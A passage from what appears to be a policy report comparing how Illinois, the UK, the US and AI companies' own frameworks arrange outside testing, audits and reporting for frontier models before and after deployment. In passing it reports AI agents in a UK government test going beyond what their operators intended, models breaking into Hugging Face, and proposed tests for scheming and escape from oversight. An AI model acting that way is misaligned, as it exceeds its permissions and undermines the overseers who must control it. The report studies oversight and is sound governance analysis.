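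Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the auditors. They borrow the idea partly from the American board that collects mandatory fees and oversees the auditors of public companies. Their full scheme also needs a licensing body, an authority to settle disputes over access and panels to review contested findings, which is a lot to set up for the few companies that Illinois covers. Under a simpler reform, the developer would still pay, but the state would assign the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers the cost of running the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way if the legislature agreed.

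Paper compliance is harder to fix because each developer writes the framework that its auditor uses, so an audit can reward vague promises. One company might promise to test for biological risks every time a model's training compute doubles, and miss one test. Another might promise to test "as appropriate" and do very little. Auditors may publicly report a deviation by the first company and none by the second.

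The auditor's assessment of internal controls helps somewhat, since it may reveal that a company with a vague framework also has nobody clearly in charge of it. Readers can also compare the published frameworks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were written mainly for company accounts and don't specify how often to test a model for biological risks. Until suitable standards exist, the state could reduce the problem by requiring frameworks to name specific tests and dates.

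### What an audit would find in the running example

Suppose the developer gives the outside evaluator access to its model on March 1, 2028, starts using the model internally three weeks later and releases it in late May. In its framework, the developer promises an outside test before extensive internal use, and another if further training raises the model's score on a coding benchmark by more than ten points. In April, further training raises the score by 15 points, and nobody arranges a second test.

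An auditor who arrives in October should be able to find the missed test by comparing the training records with the framework. The auditor can also check whether the transparency report described the first test honestly and whether the developer sent Illinois its summaries of internal risk. If the auditor finishes in December, the public could read about the missed test in January 2029, about eight months after customers got the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they would add continuous automated checks and a review after each major change. A review in April could have caught the missed test before release.

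The auditor could easily miss a more dangerous problem. Suppose the model can help an amateur make a toxin, but the evaluator didn't discover this in three weeks of testing. The auditor would see that the test took place as promised and record that the developer complied. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or to ask whether three weeks was long enough.

If the developer cancels the release in May and keeps the model for its own engineers, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, and its summaries to the state stay confidential. The audit still goes ahead. The developer might redact the model's name, but the public could learn that the developer broke its own testing rule on an unreleased model.

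## Government testing by agreement in the UK and the United States

The British and American governments test AI models by running them, sometimes before release, whereas an auditor in Illinois will check a developer's records but may never run its models. The governments can do this mostly because developers agree to it. When a test depends on consent, it hardly matters whether the law classes it as development or deployment, because the developer can agree or refuse at any stage. The classification would matter more if testing became compulsory, which lawmakers in both countries have considered, or if Congress barred the states from regulating AI development.

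### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), says the institute has more than 100 technical specialists. It can hire people, sign contracts and run tests on the ordinary authority of a government department, but it can't order a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its access as dependent on developers' goodwill and notes that only legislation could change that. *Guardrails for growth*, by a committee of MPs (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), adds that the institute isn't a regulator, so if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nothing guarantees that the company will act.

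To test an unreleased model, the institute has to agree with the developer on which version it will have access to and for how long. Its tests cover hacking, help with chemical and biological weapons, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a model. British law gives this work no special status, apart from a planned defense for people authorized to test models for child abuse images.

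No statute requires the institute to publish its results either. In 2024 it said its policy was to publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential. The Freedom of Information Act applies to the institute, but the Act's exemptions for national security and commercial interests would probably cover most of what an outsider would want to know about an unreleased model. In practice the government decides what to publish, within whatever limits it accepted in return for access.

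The institute's work on hacking is one example of what this access yields. In May 2026 it published results on the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above the trend. At that rate, the length would grow, for example, from one hour to eight hours in 15 months.

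A single developer's tests of its own models couldn't establish a trend like this across the industry, but the institute could have measured much of it by testing models already on sale. Early access mainly adds time, which is more useful when a test finds something to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and a developer would much rather learn about those before the public can exploit them.

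Government testers can also cause accidents. In the summer of 2026 the institute reported an incident of its own, one of several in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan explains that the institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, another gap the MPs' committee wants to close.

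### Seventeen days without early access

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

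Goodwill may already have been weakening. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 report in the Telegraph that American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report to the restoration of access. On October 12, the minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with developers and the US government.

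A 17-day hold could use up nearly all the time that outside testers often get with a model before launch. A developer that kept to its launch date would have released the model before the institute had properly examined it. Britain had no legal remedy, because the companies had never been legally required to give it access.

### The British cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers the defenses of essential services such as hospitals, power and water. During 2026 the government began to consider using it for AI too. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In his October statement, Narayan mentioned ways to identify and report near misses, and to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

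The UK government tabled an amendment on October 19, and descriptions of it differ a lot. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and to prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article against the amendment, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, order them to run tests, and punish those that refused.

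Both accounts could be partly right, since ministers can ask for a broad power and plan to use it narrowly. But Smith's explanation of how the clause would apply to developers suggests that it may not cover unreleased models. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. An unreleased model has no such customers, so the government might gain power over a developer through a model it already sells, and then have to argue that this power extends to the next one.

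Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it. Smith also worries that regulation will delay access to foreign models that Britain depends on, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures make it plausible that some developers would respond to a duty to submit models for testing by launching later in Britain, though they don't measure the effect of such a duty.

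The MPs' committee disagrees and lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It also accepts that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A compulsory power might therefore work best against London-based Google DeepMind, which already cooperates, and worst against foreign developers with no British office.

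The UK Parliament also published an amendment by Baroness Kidron that would give the institute a formal role. The bill exempts small providers of certain digital services. Under the amendment, a provider would lose that exemption if the institute or the Information Commission determined that its service posed a risk to public safety, national security or important computer systems. The amendment would not give the institute access to models, so the institute would still need a way to get evidence.

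In mid-November, a month after the government tabled its clause, the committee still described the institute's access as voluntary, as did Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Even if the clause becomes law in a broad form, the institute may not know whether it can demand an unreleased model until secondary legislation is passed.

### The American duty that began with development

For just under 15 months, the United States had a policy of requiring reports on models still in development. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence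 data. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the weights, and to share the results of their red-team tests.

This duty applied whether or not a company released its model. In the running example, the developer would have had to tell the government about the model before the evaluator saw it, even if the release was later canceled. Officials would have known which large models existed, including those that companies kept for themselves. But the order required companies to report test results without requiring them to run tests, so a company that had done little testing would have had little to report.

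The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized them. President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the reporting duty on his own because it came from the order. The underlying law allowed the government to ask for reports but did not require them.

### The Center's agreements

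The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements' central term, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release".

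That wording covers testing before and after a launch, so nobody needs to decide whether a test belongs to development or deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include all the frontier companies. The center can still publish results when the parties agree. In late 2024, it and the British institute released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The center has no power to stop a release, so a developer could launch a model despite unfavorable findings.

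### Executive Order 14409 and the hacking tests

President Trump issued his own order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cybersecurity and sets up a classified process to measure how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the order sets no threshold for that decision.

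Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen important systems. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

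The 30 days count back from the date the partners get access, which may be well before a public launch. In a restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, the government would get access to the model before the selected organizations. This sequence makes sense for hacking ability, because even a small group of recipients can leak or misuse a model. But if a developer never plans to share a model, there is no date to count back from. The developer could still ask for an assessment during development, though the order gives it no particular reason to.

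In the running example, if the 30 days came just before the release to customers, employees would already have relied on the model for a month when government testers arrived. The testers could still find problems in time to protect customers, but they could not warn the company before internal use began.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence under the order, which expressly doesn't authorize a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing models. If government testers found that a model could break into a bank's computer systems, the order wouldn't stop the developer from releasing it the next day. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, nonetheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, and considers the new arrangements significant even though the order is voluntary in form.

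Officials completed the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House has not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore know the purpose of the tests and the maximum length of the review, but not which models qualify or what a developer promises when it joins.

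Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train on published hacking tests and criminals might learn from them which weaknesses worry the government most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified process but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It recommends that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models independently, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The second proposal is easier to defend, since knowing how the government chooses partners such as power utilities wouldn't help a developer cheat on a hacking test.

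The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days could be too short. Collecting sensitive details about every leading model on federal computers would also create an attractive target for hackers.

### How voluntary the American tests are

A developer can refuse a test without breaking any rule in the order, but it may still have reason to fear refusing. TechTarget doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or want to. The government is also eager to buy advanced models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced ones broadly available to national security staff.

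The administration has pressured developers more directly. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The request about British testers followed in September. A developer would reasonably consider all this before turning down an invitation from the same officials.

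This kind of pressure can get a model tested sooner than a statute would, but it is hard to rely on or challenge. A company can appeal a license decision, and the public can read the standard behind it, but an informal request may have no standard and no right of appeal. The administration withdrew its request about British testers in less than three weeks, and nothing would prevent it from making another.

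### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in Congress on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy, rather than inviting them to. Kwon and Casper report that the program would test for scheming, loss of control, and a model's potential to escape human oversight.

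The duty in section 4(a) of the bill would cover anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they have deployed it. Officials could request the code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) would ban developers that don't comply from deploying their systems. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

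A company that trains a model to automate its own research would arguably have to take part, if that research counts as use in interstate commerce. But if it refused, the ban would not affect it, because the model never leaves the company's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal model for years in technical violation of section 4(a). Officials might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release. A fine for refusing could in principle apply to such a company, but only once someone noticed the refusal.

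This is odd for a bill about loss of control, because the ban protects customers from an untested model but not the employees who work with it.

The definition also creates a problem for outside evaluators. As Kwon and Casper quote it, it lacks the state laws' exception for evaluation. The three-week loan in the running example might therefore count as deployment, at least if the developer sent the weights to the evaluator. If the evaluator only queried a model on the developer's servers, the answer would depend on whether "outside the custody" describes the model or the person using it. A developer already in the federal program could make the loan either way, but one that had not yet joined might have to keep the model from independent testers, even though the bill's supporters presumably want such testing. Adding the state laws' exception would fix this without weakening the ban on commercial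 release.

The bill has not become law. The Congressional Research Service lists another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

### If Congress reserved "development" for itself

Because federal law doesn't require testing, the state laws are the main binding American rules on frontier models. Their opponents have tried several times to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration also asked Congress to act.

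The March 2026 National Policy Framework for AI recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and could decide how their own agencies use AI. But states could not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. The proposal would therefore leave the regulation of development to Congress and give states only partial control over use.

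Under a law like that, whether testing counts as development or deployment could decide who may require it. If California required three weeks of outside testing before any frontier model could be released in the state, a developer would argue that testing an unreleased model is part of making it, so California was regulating development. California would answer that the company could still develop whatever it liked, and that the state had only set a condition for selling to Californians.

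The Supreme Court rejected a similar answer in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned slaughtering pigs that could not walk and selling their meat. A federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that it overrode both bans for federally inspected slaughterhouses. The Court reasoned that otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by writing its rules as limits on sales.

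California did better in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Court rejected a challenge to the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. Most of those pigs were raised in other states. The challengers relied on the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce and had no federal statute that reserved the subject. Together, the two cases suggest that California can probably make testing a condition of sale today, but could lose this power if Congress reserved "development" in broad terms.

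Some state duties would be easier to defend. For example, a rule that a hospital must test a chatbot before using it with patients concerns use on any ordinary reading. The summaries of risk from internal use are harder to classify. California could point to the word "use" in its own statute, but a developer would say that engineers who use a model to build its successor are developing AI. The state laws list "developing" and "evaluating" separately, which helps the states a little, but a court would be interpreting Congress's word "development" and would not have to follow California's usage. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by saying whether "development" includes safety testing.

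There are good arguments for a national rule on testing. The same model serves the whole country, and fifty slightly different sets of required tests would waste the time of scarce evaluators. Federal testers can also use classified information about hacking and weapons that state officials usually can't see.

The three state frontier laws are nearly identical, so developers don't yet face close to fifty different systems. Federal testing is voluntary, and the August framework covers only hacking and has secret terms. If Congress removed the states' power to set these rules without adding a duty of its own, a developer could refuse every outside test without breaking any American law on frontier AI. Making federal testing compulsory would meet most of this objection, and the federal audit draft of June 2026 at least pairs its override of state law with required audits.

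By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither the March recommendation nor that draft. States can therefore still try to require outside evaluation of unreleased models, although California, New York and Illinois have so far chosen not to.

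## How AI companies' own frameworks define deployment

Where no law requires a safety test, the developer's own framework usually determines when one happens. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve. Frameworks were voluntary until California began requiring large developers to publish and follow one, as New York will from January 2027. A company's own definition of deployment can therefore become enforceable, even where it is broader than the state's.

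### The current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it yet. METR's comparison uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

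| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use count as deployment? | Yes, under the separate heading "internally deployed" | Yes for major AI agents, but the main release rule seems to concern outside users | Yes for risks from automated AI research, if the use is large-scale |
| What triggers an assessment? | The passing of three to six months, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | A new or changed model that might cross a capability threshold | Regular tests meant to give warning before a model crosses a threshold |
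| Safeguards before release | Named protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons | Required once a model reaches "High" | A reviewed safety case once a model reaches a threshold |
| Safeguards during development | Security and monitoring plans, with no unconditional promise to pause | Security controls at "High", broader safeguards at "Critical" | Security controls that increase with capability |
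| Outside evaluators | A yearly check of procedures; a full review is compulsory only for some heavily redacted reports | When OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing and it is feasible | At the company's discretion |
| Publication | Regular Risk Reports, with redactions | Findings with each frontier release | Aims to tell governments about serious risks it hasn't controlled |

### Which uses count

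Anthropic distinguishes "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models but defines neither term. Most cases are still easy to classify. A chatbot on sale is publicly deployed, and a model that writes code for Anthropic's engineers is internally deployed. The three-week loan in the running example fits neither description well, because the public can't use the model and the evaluator isn't doing the company's work.

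OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its own staff use. Its rule for "High" models forbids deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk, but it is less clear whether giving the model to employees counts as deployment. OpenAI's answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) suggests that it doesn't. Asked about internal deployment, OpenAI pointed to its rule for "Critical" models, the most dangerous class, which need extra safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI ever releases them. OpenAI added that it had no such model at the time.

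OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is clearer, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed test environments. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse by large numbers of people. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, whatever the model's capability level. The company's stated practice therefore goes further than its published framework.

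Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, before it launches a model that has reached one of its thresholds. When it introduced version 3.0 of its framework, it extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models that could speed up AI research. An internal model that was dangerous only because it could help with weapons would not need a safety case.

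The commitments in Amazon's framework depend more heavily on release. METR found that the framework included conditions for halting deployment but not development, whereas the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks of the time included both. Amazon promised to apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crossed one of its thresholds, even if it kept the model in-house, but did not specify when it would stop training.

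### Time, capability and release as triggers

From October 2024, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Its current policy has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones.

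Anthropic must include an internal model in the report if it has concluded that the model poses significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. The only risks that count are a misaligned model doing damage in a high-stakes setting and the automation of research. Any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy qualifies. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier in these ways than any it has publicly analyzed.

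The 30 days start from Anthropic's decision, not the first day of use, so employees could rely on a model for weeks before the period begins. But the promise doesn't depend on a release. Under Anthropic's rule, the public could read about a much riskier model during the running example's two months of internal use, and would still read about it if the developer canceled the release. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", which would leave out a canceled model.

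Neither of Anthropic's deadlines requires a test before internal use begins, but its August 2026 Risk Report describes a review at that point. Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes. If the review counts as one of those safeguards, Anthropic could drop it and still comply by disclosing the change in the next report.

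Anthropic added some promises on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait doesn't seem to stop engineers from using the model for other work. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize. They aren't in version 3.4 of its policy, which was still current on December 2.

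Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. During the pause, the rules for public models will not apply to the newest ones, and the public will depend on the narrower rules for internal models.

OpenAI relies more on what a model can do. It first applied its "Critical" rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra. According to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI's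 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the evidence about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

This is decent evidence that a rule written in advance can slow a company down before release. It also shows that the threshold was high. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had that label. OpenAI's framework may have required security controls around those two models, but it didn't require the broader safeguards during development.

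### One finding under two frameworks

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can substitute for a world-leading specialist and could help a well-funded team design and spread a new pathogen at least as harmful as the one that caused COVID-19. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI would also classify it as Critical, a level whose definition, as METR quotes it, includes enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector".

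After the finding, OpenAI would immediately have to put safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never meant to sell the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do, and OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

Anthropic would have to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters that block dangerous answers, access controls, and security against theft. It would also identify the most worrying ways someone could misuse the model and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them. In a separate column of its policy, Anthropic says every developer at this point should make a strong argument that even a well-resourced group could neither misuse the model nor steal it. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting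 that standard unless other developers do too.

Anthropic's policy includes some promises to delay, for example if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. But these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. They wouldn't cover a model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at AI research.

OpenAI would therefore have the firmer duty to act before release. If the model stayed in-house, though, neither company would have promised to tell the public about it promptly. OpenAI ties publication to releases, and Anthropic's 30-day promise for internal models doesn't cover biological weapons. Anthropic may reasonably think its own employees are unlikely to build one, but thieves could still steal the weights, a danger Anthropic takes seriously in the same policy.

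### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose the developer in the running example promises in its framework to get an outside test before any deployment, "including internal deployment", and then skips the test. The statute still doesn't count the two months of internal use as deployment, but the developer has violated California law by breaking its own framework.

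If the developer had written only "before deployment", it could argue that "deployment" has the same meaning as in the statute, which would be a natural reading of a document written to satisfy that statute. The test would then be due only before release, so three words in a company's framework could move a legal deadline by two months.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers had cut from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. For example, one skipped test might count as a single violation, or as a separate one for each model that needed it. Even several million dollars would be a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case may matter more.

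Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for complying with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use its new Frontier Compliance Framework for this, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's law and the EU's. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

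So the definitions that get the most public attention are probably not the ones California can enforce most easily. The companies' voluntary policies and compliance documents also differ in substance. Anthropic's current voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, so a finding like the one about Astra wouldn't cross any of its thresholds on that ground alone. Its compliance framework does cover cyberattacks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists scheduled reviews in OpenAI's compliance document, including a yearly assessment of the framework and, for the most capable models under EU rules, a check at least every six months on whether their reports need updating.

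California could try to enforce the voluntary documents as well. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits this definition. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has already identified that document. It could add that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the statute, to refer to dangers such as existential threats. That would be a good reply, because the broader reading would punish companies for promising more than the law requires. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to a company that ignored its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it.

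### Changing the promise

A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can rewrite it. If the change is material, California law requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a developer removes its promise of an outside test from its framework on March 1, gives the untested model to its engineers on March 2 and publishes the change on March 31. It could argue that it followed the framework in force on each day. The Attorney General could answer that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, so the old promise applied until March 31. The statute doesn't settle this. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by changing the rule the day before. Anthropic avoids the problem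 in its voluntary policy by promising to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

Anthropic has used its freedom to change its framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version of February 24, 2026 replaced that commitment with plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

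Two months earlier, when it published its compliance framework, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The rewrite was public, and the law would have allowed a similar change to the compliance framework too, as long as Anthropic gave notice.

Four more versions had appeared by July 8, and two of them revised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the latest wording, a model that dramatically speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold on that ground if other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady. The wording matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions that make a full outside review compulsory. The other is that Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

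### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

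All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its word. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores involve some subjective judgment, and they measure what companies have written down rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Established industries have also had decades to develop the practices that serve as the benchmark. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, which removed a firm commitment but added regular Risk Reports, so the current version could score higher or lower.

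### Flexibility or fixed triggers

The companies' best evidence for flexibility is their own experience. Anthropic once had to repeat its comprehensive assessments after every three months of improvements to a model. It doubled the interval after finding that its teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. It also found that specific methods soon went out of date. A framework that named one biology test in 2024 might have committed the company to running it long after every new model could pass.

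Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Stelling and colleagues see a danger in this reasoning, because if each company measures its risk against its competitors', they can all lower their standards together without any looking unusually reckless.

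Critics also want fixed limits because outsiders can see when a company relaxes them. If a company promises to test a model before employees use it and later deletes that promise, anyone can spot the change by comparing the two versions. A company that promises only to test "as appropriate" can test less without changing the text.

The arguments for flexibility are stronger for some promises than for others. Tests go out of date, so a company should be free to choose its methods, but this doesn't justify leaving open whether it tests before internal use. A company that promises unconditionally to pause risks falling behind its competitors, but a promise to test, or to publish the results a few months later, carries much less of that risk.

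A fixed numerical threshold isn't enough either if the company can choose when to test its models against it. METR found that xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores to set its thresholds, but didn't list xAI among the companies that had said when or how often they would evaluate their models.

A company could instead specify when it will test and leave the methods open. It might promise a short test before employees first use a model, another before the model gets new tools or permissions, and a thorough assessment every six months. This would avoid most of the burden Anthropic complained about, because only the short tests would be frequent. METR (2025) published a framework text that already covers models a company develops, sells or uses, and provides for separate risk reports on internal use. If a developer put such promises in its compliance framework, California could enforce a test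 before internal use without changing its definition of "deploy".

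## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more access than the companies' safety frameworks required. Both said they would host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access close to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can study a model during training, while employees use it, and after its release to customers. But the company has to agree to the terms, and by October evaluators and companies were disputing what evaluators could publish.

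### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who decides what it can see, who designs the tests and who controls what it publishes. The more of these the developer controls, the weaker a favorable finding is as evidence of safety.

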